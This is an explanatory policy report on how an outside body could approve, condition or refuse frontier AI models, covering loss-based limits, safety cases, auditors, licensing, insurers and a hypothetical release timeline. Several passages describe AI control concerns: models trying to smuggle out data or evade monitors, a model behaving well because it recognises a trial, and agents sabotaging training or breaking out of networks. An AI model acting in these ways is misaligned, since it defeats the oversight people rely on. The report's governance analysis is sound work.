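Here N is the number of pieces of text, and each p is the probability the model gave to the piece that came next. Developers measure the loss after pretraining and before reinforcement learning. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, and OpenAI's latest models score below 0.8, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). Developers would promise not to cross a limit until they understood their models better and had better tools to monitor them. They would also check one another's safety claims.

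Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, took up the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wanted developers to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold, with the first one set according to whether people can still monitor what models do. But the proposal leaves out what an approver would need most. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

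Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss figures and welcomed work on shared measures, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. His best evidence came from OpenAI's models. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the figures, in which the capability score comes from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests:

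| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

If developers had agreed never to go below a loss of 0.89, the limit would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Reinforcement learning produced much of the difference between GPT-4o and o3. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan worried that a limit on loss would push companies to rely even more on reinforcement learning, which might make their models less safe.

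The problem would have persisted for years. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that OpenAI's pretraining scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. It also quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score. Without such predictions, it is very hard to choose a threshold score in advance.

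A company could also manipulate the measure. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) imagine a model that never produces the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity is infinite and it passes any limit, however capable it is. An auditor would spot that trick at once but might miss a subtler one without reading the training code and data. The paper also warns that companies could save up better training methods during the limit and then advance very quickly once it was lifted.

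They still favoured the proposal, if a reasonable third party acted as judge, because it would slow development and developers could improve the standard later. Kaplan preferred three other measures: a capability score taken after all training, direct tests of whether a model can evade its monitors, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, similarly thought that monitoring and AI's share of development work deserved at least as much attention as the usual performance measures.

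According to Faisal, Kaplan treats a low loss as a sign that a model has at least a certain level of ability, while a high loss does not establish an upper limit on that ability. An approver could therefore use a low loss as an early warning that a model needs a full review, but could not exempt a model from review because its loss is high.

Computing power would be an even weaker guide. Faisal reports that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some of its most advanced, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold above which California's main duties begin.

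### What the developer would have to show

In several British industries, including nuclear power and offshore oil, a company must present a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. The format suits AI because developers can use different safeguards and a reviewer can challenge each step separately.

*A sketch of an AI control safety case* (Korbak and colleagues, 2025) outlines how an AI company could argue that an agent it uses internally will not smuggle out sensitive data. A red team, which plays the attacker, builds models that deliberately try to do so in a copy of the agent's working environment. The argument then rests on three claims: the red team has brought out the model's full ability to steal data, the safeguards work at least as well in real use as in the test, and the developer has estimated the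 real risk cautiously from the results.

The imaginary developer could make a similar argument about its 10,000 agents. If its monitor catches every one of 3,000 independent test attacks, it can be about 95% confident that the monitor misses fewer than one attack in 1,000. But that holds only if real attacks resemble the test attacks. A reviewer would want to know who designed the test attacks and to add some that the developer had not seen.

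A safety case can also take the place of thinking about safety. BAE Systems and the British Ministry of Defence produced one for the Nimrod between 2001 and 2005, and it missed the danger that led to the fire over Afghanistan shortly afterwards. Haddon-Cave found that its writers had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years. BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified when it presented its work as finished, and the independent adviser, QinetiQ, had supported the sign-off without checking the work properly.

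Anthropic's risk reports come closest to real safety cases for frontier models, and METR's reviews of them come closest to an outside assessment. METR's October review of the misalignment argument showed that a careful reader could accept a developer's conclusion while rejecting much of the reasoning behind it. A binding process would have to specify what happens in that case.

Larsen and colleagues thought a promise to write a viable safety case was easier to manipulate than a perplexity limit, because the limit at least involves a number. An approver could reduce this problem by requiring certain tests in every safety case. Developers do not yet share a test even for something as simple as loss. Kaplan warned that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so readers can compare the shape of two companies' curves but not their height. Larsen and colleagues thought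 a third party could fairly easily build a shared set of texts for measuring loss. Tests of whether a model can deceive its monitors would be harder to standardise, because a developer could train its model on a published test.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own measures and protect the criteria from such gaming. They also want auditors to have access to the model's internals, the training process, records of computing use and company decisions, and interviews with staff. A few auditors could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement, or an AI system could summarise it for them. The summary would be a weak safeguard if the model under review wrote it.

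Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four levels, according to how much confidence each level justifies. At the lowest, which they describe as the best of current practice, auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors have more access and examine the whole company. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues consider the top two levels impossible for now, for technical and organisational reasons. An approver that started work today would therefore have to accept some risk that a developer had misled it.

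They also propose that findings expire automatically when their main assumptions stop being true. For the 10,000 agents, approval might lapse if the company retrained the model or gave it access to new systems. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed tracking some of what an approver would want to follow: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee agents, and how companies divide their computing power.

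### Who could review it

Reviewing even this one application would require people who can read training code, test a monitor, judge a company's computer security and question its staff. Few people can do any of these things for frontier AI systems, and AI companies can pay them far more than a government can.

The public bodies are small but not negligible. In 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models for the government, had more than 100 technical staff. The EU AI Office had more than 125 employees, but they included lawyers, economists and administrators, and supervising the most capable models was only part of their work. METR has six people at Anthropic, which gives a rough guide to what a regulator would need. Teams of that size at five developers would total 30 people, mostly studying misalignment and automated research. Covering biological weapons, cyberattacks and security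 as well might take 100 or more.

A government could afford that many people but might struggle to find them. An AI regulator as outnumbered as the FAA office that oversaw Boeing's certification unit would also be tempted to delegate its findings to the companies' own employees.

Private auditors could fill some of the gap, but an auditor that depends on a developer's fees has a reason to be lenient. In 2000, Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding its debts. METR avoids this problem by taking no money from AI companies, but donations may not support a whole industry of reviewers.

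Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial relationships and work under standard terms, so that companies can't shop for a favourable auditor. People would also have to wait before moving between auditors and developers. A nonprofit would accredit auditors and could revoke their accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. Many of the more than 40 people credited on the proposal work for organisations that assess AI companies, so they have an interest in the field growing. The safeguards may still be sound, but this interest is a reason for the government to examine the standards closely before approving them.

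Another option is to charge developers and pay the reviewers from public funds. EASA charges manufacturers for certification, and a manufacturer that dislikes the result can't go to another European agency instead. This prevents a company from choosing its own reviewer, though an agency funded by fees may still want to please the industry.

### Whether a sign-off would certify anything

Even with all this, an outside approver might issue a worthless certificate. METR doubted that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if one existed, and an approver using the same methods would be just as likely to miss it. Its approval could even do harm by giving the public false confidence and the developer an excuse.

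Conditional approval would limit the damage from a mistake. The approver might let the developer run 1,000 agents for 30 days, with people reviewing every change the agents make to training code, and allow more only if the logs contained no attempts to evade monitoring. This helps with dangers that give some warning and that people can reverse. It would do little if the model behaved well because it recognised the trial, or if the developer had already published the model's weights. In those cases, the approver would need much stronger evidence before granting any approval.

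Special conditions, like those the FAA wrote for the 787's batteries, are a less complete answer. They must provide the same level of safety as existing rules, and no comparable rules exist for AI. In a new frontier model, almost everything that matters may be novel. Special conditions also help little if the regulator accepts poor evidence that the company has met them, as happened with the 787. Still, an approver that had written similar conditions for several models could turn them into permanent general rules.

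The approver's decision would depend most on who bears the burden of proof. METR's best guess was that the risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but it found the evidence far from adequate for ruling out misalignment. On that evidence, an approver that had to prove the models dangerous would have to approve them. If Anthropic had to prove them safe instead, the approver could refuse. It could also permit their use only until tests showed that their abilities had grown, since METR's guess rested mainly on those abilities being limited. The usual objection to requiring proof of safety is that nobody can prove a powerful model safe, so the requirement would amount to a ban. To avoid an accidental ban, the approver would have to publish in advance what evidence it would accept for each kind of use, including uses with so little access that weak evidence would be enough.

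An approver could also check many things without a settled measure of risk. An inspector with a list of required safeguards and access to the logs would have had a good chance of finding the gap in Anthropic's misuse filters and the agents that ran without monitoring. A certificate might confirm only that the promised safeguards were switched on and had withstood independent attacks. It would cover the kinds of failure that have already happened, but it should state plainly that the probability of a catastrophe remains unknown.

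## Who could hold the power to refuse, and how it would work

A certificate means little unless the body that issues it can withhold it. The main candidates for that power are a national licensing agency, the EU's AI Office if it were given wider powers, private verifiers licensed by a government, insurers, and an international body.

| Candidate | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing agency | Could refuse internal use as well as release | Politicians may put pressure on it |
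| AI Office with prior approval | Already has legal access to models and can impose fines | The AI Act does not cover models that a company keeps for its own research |
| Private verifiers | Can hire specialists faster than a government can | A developer may choose and pay its own judge |
| Insurers | Lose money if they underestimate a risk | Lose only as much as the policy covers |
| International body | Could apply one standard everywhere | Needs the consent of rival governments |

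### Licences and vetoes

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) gave an early argument for licences. A regulator can fine a company only after it has broken the rules, but a company that needs a licence has to show that it complies before going ahead. The paper suggested requiring a licence to release a model widely, and possibly also to develop one, because a model can do harm before its release. One precedent it cited was the special certificate that experimental aircraft need before test flights in the United States.

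They thought licences were justified only where evidence pointed to possible large-scale harm and other rules seemed inadequate. They also worried that rushed rules would write immature methods into law. The evidence of danger is stronger now that OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents have broken into other organisations' systems, but the methods are still immature.

Carpenter and Ezell (2024) were more doubtful in *An FDA for AI?*, which considers whether the approach of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would suit frontier models. A regulator would struggle to define the product, because many companies may help develop and adapt a model. Some possible harms are also so uncertain that nobody can give them meaningful probabilities. Carpenter and Ezell thought better tests and experience with other AI rules could help with some of these problems.

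*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes copying the FAA more closely. A developer planning to train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations would first need permission, based on the developer's security and a forecast of the model's abilities. During training, the developer would agree with the agency on a list of requirements, including special conditions for unusual features (the Airbus A380 had 32). The developer would then run the agreed tests, and the agency would repeat some of them, preferably without revealing in advance which ones. The final approval would specify how the developer could use the model.

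This process could handle a changing product, as the FAA does when a manufacturer modifies an aircraft. But the computing threshold is outdated, because Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less computing power than that. The proposal was also based on a new generation of models every one or two years, but Anthropic went from Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Mythos 5 in about four months.

American lawmakers have mostly discussed weaker powers. A House draft from June 2026 would require twice-yearly audits of four leading developers and freeze state laws on AI development for three years (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A bipartisan bill in July would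 let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026).

Senate negotiators went further in September with a draft that would let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe. A company could challenge the decision in federal court (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The negotiators had not published a text or agreed on who would run the safety tests.

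A power to block is weaker than a licence, because the model comes out unless the government acts in time. *Certified Safe* overstates the power to force recalls when it treats a regulator that has it as effectively an approval regulator. An understaffed agency may never use that power, and the FAA let the 737 MAX keep flying after the first crash although it could have grounded the plane. Under a licensing law, an agency that did nothing would delay safe models but also keep dangerous ones from being released.

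Anthropic reportedly gave lawmakers its own draft bill in October, which would limit government action to imminent, catastrophic risks such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, according to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026). Critics objected that companies would dictate how many deaths were acceptable. The draft would make arbitrary intervention harder, but requiring a risk to be imminent could also prevent a justified refusal. METR found Anthropic's evidence far from adequate for ruling out misalignment, and a government that had to show imminent danger could not act on that finding.

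### Europe, private verifiers, insurers and an international body

The EU could amend the AI Act to require the AI Office's approval for the most dangerous models. The Office already has powers that a new agency would have to wait for. However, a developer could still run its research agents in California without the Office's approval. The Office is also part of the European Commission, which promotes Europe's AI industry and negotiates trade with the United States. EASA, the EU's aviation regulator, is a separate agency, and companies can appeal its certification decisions to an independent Board of Appeal. An AI approver would need similar independence from the Commission.

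In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed laws creating a framework for private, independent verification organisations and a state registry of AI auditors, as StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reported. The verification scheme is voluntary, according to Telecompaper's *Californian law-makers back voluntary AI safety framework with third-party checks*, so a developer can release a model that no verifier has seen. A verifier's refusal to certify a model would matter only if customers, insurers or courts expected a certificate.

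Private verifiers can also depend on a developer without taking a fee from it. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI paid for the AI processing, worth about $400,000, that METR used to investigate the Hugging Face attack. A public fund for reviewers would therefore have to cover computing as well as salaries. Private specialists could then do much of the testing while a public body kept the power to refuse.

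Insurers nearly stopped aviation after the attacks of September 2001, when they gave airlines seven days' notice that they would cancel much of their cover for war and terrorism. Governments had to provide cover so that airlines could keep flying. The insurers reacted only after the disaster, and the public ended up carrying the risk.

An AI catastrophe could also cost far more than any policy would pay. Suppose a developer is insured for $1 billion, and its model has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion in damage. The insurer's expected loss is $1 million a year, and everyone else's is $99 million. The insurer has some financial incentive to demand better safeguards, but it is only 1% as large as society's.

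An international body would avoid the problem of developers moving to the most permissive country. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes national regulation alongside institutions modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. Access to the latest AI chips could depend on joining the regulatory scheme. But even in nuclear power and aviation, international bodies leave licensing to governments. The IAEA inspects nuclear material but does not license reactors, and ICAO audits how States oversee aviation but does not certify aircraft.

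A national agency is therefore the most plausible holder of the power to refuse, at least at first. It could hire private testers, require insurance for smaller losses, and submit to international audits.

### An illustrative ladder

The following ladder, which no government or developer uses, combines capability tiers like those in the EU Code with the rule in the FAA's Air Traffic Organization (ATO) that larger risks need more senior approval.

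| Situation | Who may accept the risk |
|---|---|
| A change within the range already approved | A product manager |
| A model that reaches a new tier below the top one | An executive outside product development, together with a board committee |
| A model in the top tier | The outside approver, after the executive and the committee have signed the application |
| Risk above the legal limit, even with safeguards | Nobody |

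The model's abilities without safeguards determine who decides whether to accept the risk. If the choice of decision-maker depended on the risk that remains with safeguards, a developer could avoid outside review by overestimating how well its own filters work. The remaining risk instead determines whether anyone may accept it. The ATO uses initial and predicted residual risk in the same way.

The weak point is the choice of tier, as it was when Boeing rated the 737 MAX's flight-control software. The approver would therefore have to check a sample of the models a company had placed in lower tiers and penalise the company for hiding relevant test results.

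If a model already in use turns out to exceed the limit, switching it off at once could also harm people, for example where hospitals rely on it. The approver could give essential users a short period to replace it, with a fixed end date. The ATO's rules on existing hazards don't set such a date.

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recommends that developers start by publishing who holds each power to decide. A contract could then give an outside supervisor the power to stop a model, and legislation could make the arrangement permanent. A company could adopt the first two levels without waiting for a law. The paper also recommends keeping a record of each important decision that names the person who made it and includes any objections raised beforehand. The supervisor would know who had objected, but the public would not, so junior staff could object with less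 fear for their careers.

### One release and one incident

The imaginary developer from earlier wants to run 10,000 research agents and start selling the model three months later. Its tests put the model in the top tier for cyberattacks. The approver has 21 days to decide on internal use and 45 days to decide on release.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 March | An executive outside product development and a board committee sign the application for 10,000 agents |
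| 29 March | The approver allows 1,000 agents for 30 days, with people reviewing every change to training code |
| 28 April | The approver finds no attempts to evade monitoring and allows all 10,000 |
| 2 May | The developer applies to release the model |
| 20 May | The approver's testers get round the safeguards against hacking, and the clock stops |
| 30 May | The developer submits a repair, and the clock restarts |
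| 26 June | The approver allows the release but limits the hacking features to customers whose identity the developer has checked |
| 1 July | The developer releases the model |

Without the approver, the developer would have started its agents on 8 March and released the model on 8 June. The approver delays the release by 23 days. It has a larger effect inside the company, which has no agents for 21 days and a tenth of the planned number for another 30, and so loses the equivalent of 48 days' work by all 10,000 agents.

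That is a serious delay when competitors are only a few months apart, though all developers under the same law would face the same wait. The approver could shorten later reviews by reusing evidence from similar models. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest publishing how long it takes to build a system and how long it takes to check it. If the build time kept falling and the checking time did not, the public could see that reviewers were falling behind or cutting corners.

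On 20 July, a product manager changes the tone of the model's replies. The approval allows this after a standard set of tests, so nobody outside the company has to sign. The manager could not give the model access to customers' bank accounts in the same way, because that change is outside the approved range.

On 9 September, a security researcher publishes a method that lets anyone use the hacking features. The approval listed this as an event that would reopen the decision. The developer switches the features off and reports the problem within 24 hours. On 10 September, the approver formally suspends the features, leaves the rest of the model available, and asks whether the same method could turn the research agents against the company.

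The developer builds a new filter. Because it changes a safeguard on a top-tier model, a product manager can't approve it, and the executive and the board committee have to sign a new application. The approver's testers try 500 attacks and none succeeds. If the attempts are independent, the approver can be about 95% confident that fewer than one in 167 similar attacks would work. But if 10,000 people each tried once, that rate could still mean about 60 successes. On 1 October, the approver restores the features for 200 security companies and refuses to restore them for other customers.

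The approver would also review how the executive and the committee made the original decision. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that such a review should examine whether the decision-makers disclosed the evidence and answered warnings in writing, rather than blame them for every bad outcome. If executives were blamed for every bad outcome, they might refuse anything difficult, like surgeons who keep their death rates low by turning away the sickest patients.

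### Rules for the approver

The approver would also need to follow rules. When it refuses to approve a model, it should state which requirement the model failed and what evidence would change the decision. The US government gave no such public explanation when it used export controls against Anthropic's models in June 2026.

Deadlines protect companies from endless reviews, but the law must also specify what happens if the approver misses one. Congress first chose the wrong default for drugs. After a toxic medicine killed more than 100 people in 1937, it required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug, but they could start selling if the FDA didn't object within 60 days. Under this rule, FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey kept thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, off the American market by repeatedly asking for more data. In 1962, Congress extended the period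 to 180 days and required the FDA's explicit approval.

For a top-tier model, a missed deadline should not count as approval either. The developer could instead ask a court to order a decision by a certain date.

A company should also be able to appeal to people who understand the evidence and can read confidential material. In aviation, an appeal against an FAA order normally puts the order on hold unless the agency declares an emergency, while EASA's decisions normally stay in force during an appeal. EASA's approach suits a refused AI model better, because a company could otherwise release the model, or even publish its weights, before the appeal ended. Suspending a model that many people already use may do harm, so appeals against suspensions should move faster.

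Suspending a system takes practice. Rosenbacke and colleagues would not count a power to stop a system as real until someone had used it or tested it under independent observation. The approver could require each developer to shut down its research agents once a year and measure how long that takes.

The approver will have to delegate some work to the developer's employees, because they know the model best. They could run tests and confirm routine changes, but they should not choose the tier, judge the safeguards on a top-tier model or decide whether an incident reopens an approval. In those decisions, a mistake or pressure from a manager could keep the approver from learning of a danger.

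### Capture and political misuse

Reviewers may grow close to the companies they regulate, especially if they hope to work there later. Anderljung and colleagues suggested waiting periods before officials take industry jobs, rotating roles within the agency, using independent experts and involving a wide range of interest groups in writing the rules. The drawback of rotation is that a reviewer may need months to understand one company's systems. Anderljung and colleagues also warned that regulation can strengthen established companies. Small developers may need help with the cost of compliance, but a small company with a top-tier model should still meet the same safety requirements.

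A government might also use the power to punish a company it disliked or to favour a friendly one. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes protections against abuse by the state, including limits on how officials may use the information they collect, oversight boards, and powers that expire unless lawmakers renew them. However, companies could lobby against renewal to let the whole system lapse.

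Formal independence may not be enough in the United States. In 2025, President Trump dismissed members of several commissions that Congress had designed to be independent. Published criteria, written reasons and court review would leave evidence of favouritism even if the president controlled the agency's leaders. They would not stop every abuse, which is a good reason to limit the approver to severe safety risks. It should have no power over a model's political opinions, for example.

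### Who speaks for the people exposed

Under the FAA's air traffic manual, the organisations that a change affects decide whether to accept its risk. Even after a national decision to accept the risk, if a control tower can't carry out all the safety measures, or has a hazard that the national analysis missed, the FAA requires a separate analysis and local acceptance before the change starts there.

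A hospital or power company could do the same before installing an AI model. Its managers know which patients or equipment a mistake would endanger. This would let organisations that choose to use the model sign for its risk, but not the victims of criminals who use it. Those victims may never have used AI and may live in another country.

Airline passengers do not sign risk assessments, but they at least choose to fly, and the regulator's limit on risk protects them all. Requiring consent from each person exposed to AI risk would give everyone on Earth a veto. An elected legislature is a better body to set the limit, and the approver would then apply it to particular models.

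Someone should also represent the public in each case. Many American states fund an office that argues for customers when an electricity company wants to raise its prices. A public advocate for AI cases could read the confidential application, question the developer and demand written answers from the approver.

The advocate's most important right would be to appeal against an approval. If only developers could appeal, the approver would face lawsuits only when it refused models, and it might become lenient to avoid them. The US military's user representative has a stronger role, since nobody may accept a serious or high risk without that person's agreement. Giving one advocate the same power over AI would move the final decision to another official, so a right to force a second review seems safer. People abroad would still have no representative unless the law required the advocate to consider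 them.

### Rivals, open weights and lawsuits

A national approver can't stop a foreign company from publishing a model's weights. It could bar domestic cloud companies from hosting the model, but individuals could still download it. If the danger is that criminals will misuse a model, restricting a domestic developer does less good once an equally capable foreign model is freely available. The approver would have to consider that or accept that its refusals might mainly help foreign competitors.

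The argument is much weaker for internal use. If a company's agents might sabotage its next model or break out of its network, that risk is no smaller because a rival's agents are equally dangerous. Chip exports also give governments some influence over foreign developers, but only while those developers need the chips.

Lawsuits are another alternative to approval. The Senate draft would create a duty of care, requiring developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. Developers would have to consider dangers that no regulator had listed, and they could keep releasing models without waiting for approval. But a court normally acts after someone has suffered harm, and victims may struggle to prove that a particular model made an attack possible. The damage could also be many times more than the developer could pay.

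Liability works better alongside approval than in place of it. The FAA had certified the 737 MAX, but victims' families could still sue Boeing. Approval should not be a complete defence for an AI developer either, particularly if the developer withheld evidence.

An approval could give false reassurance. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that evaluators still find it very hard to design tests that reliably measure what they want to know. An approval should therefore list the uses it covers and the dangers nobody could test for, and the developer should not be allowed to advertise the model as "government-certified safe".

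### Recognising another country's decision

If every country reviewed every model separately, developers would face dozens of similar applications. Aviation regulators have reduced this duplication. Under an agreement in force since 2011, the FAA and EASA accept many of each other's findings and concentrate their own checks on matters such as novel features, but each still issues its own approval. The FAA let the 737 MAX fly again in November 2020, and EASA did the same two months later, after completing its own review.

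The two agencies can do this because their requirements are similar and each knows how the other works. AI regulators have neither advantage yet, but the Paris Call of 9 November 2026 is a first step towards both. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) gives the text and lists nine governments and nine companies as signatories, including France, Britain, Japan, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counted six countries and ten companies the day after the meeting. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

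The signatories promised to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format. That would help regulators interpret each other's evidence. But the signatories set no common limit on risk, and CeSIA, a French safety group, complained that the declaration was too weak. They also committed to sharing information about serious incidents, but left open whether this requires a new mechanism.

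Mutual recognition would require firmer terms. Regulators would need compatible tiers, access to the full file behind a foreign approval, and immediate notice when another country suspended a model. Each would also have to keep the right to refuse, because otherwise developers would apply first to the most lenient regulator and use its approval everywhere else.

The declaration also commits its signatories to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. For OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, the most important of those authorities would be American, but Congress has not yet created one with the power to approve a model.
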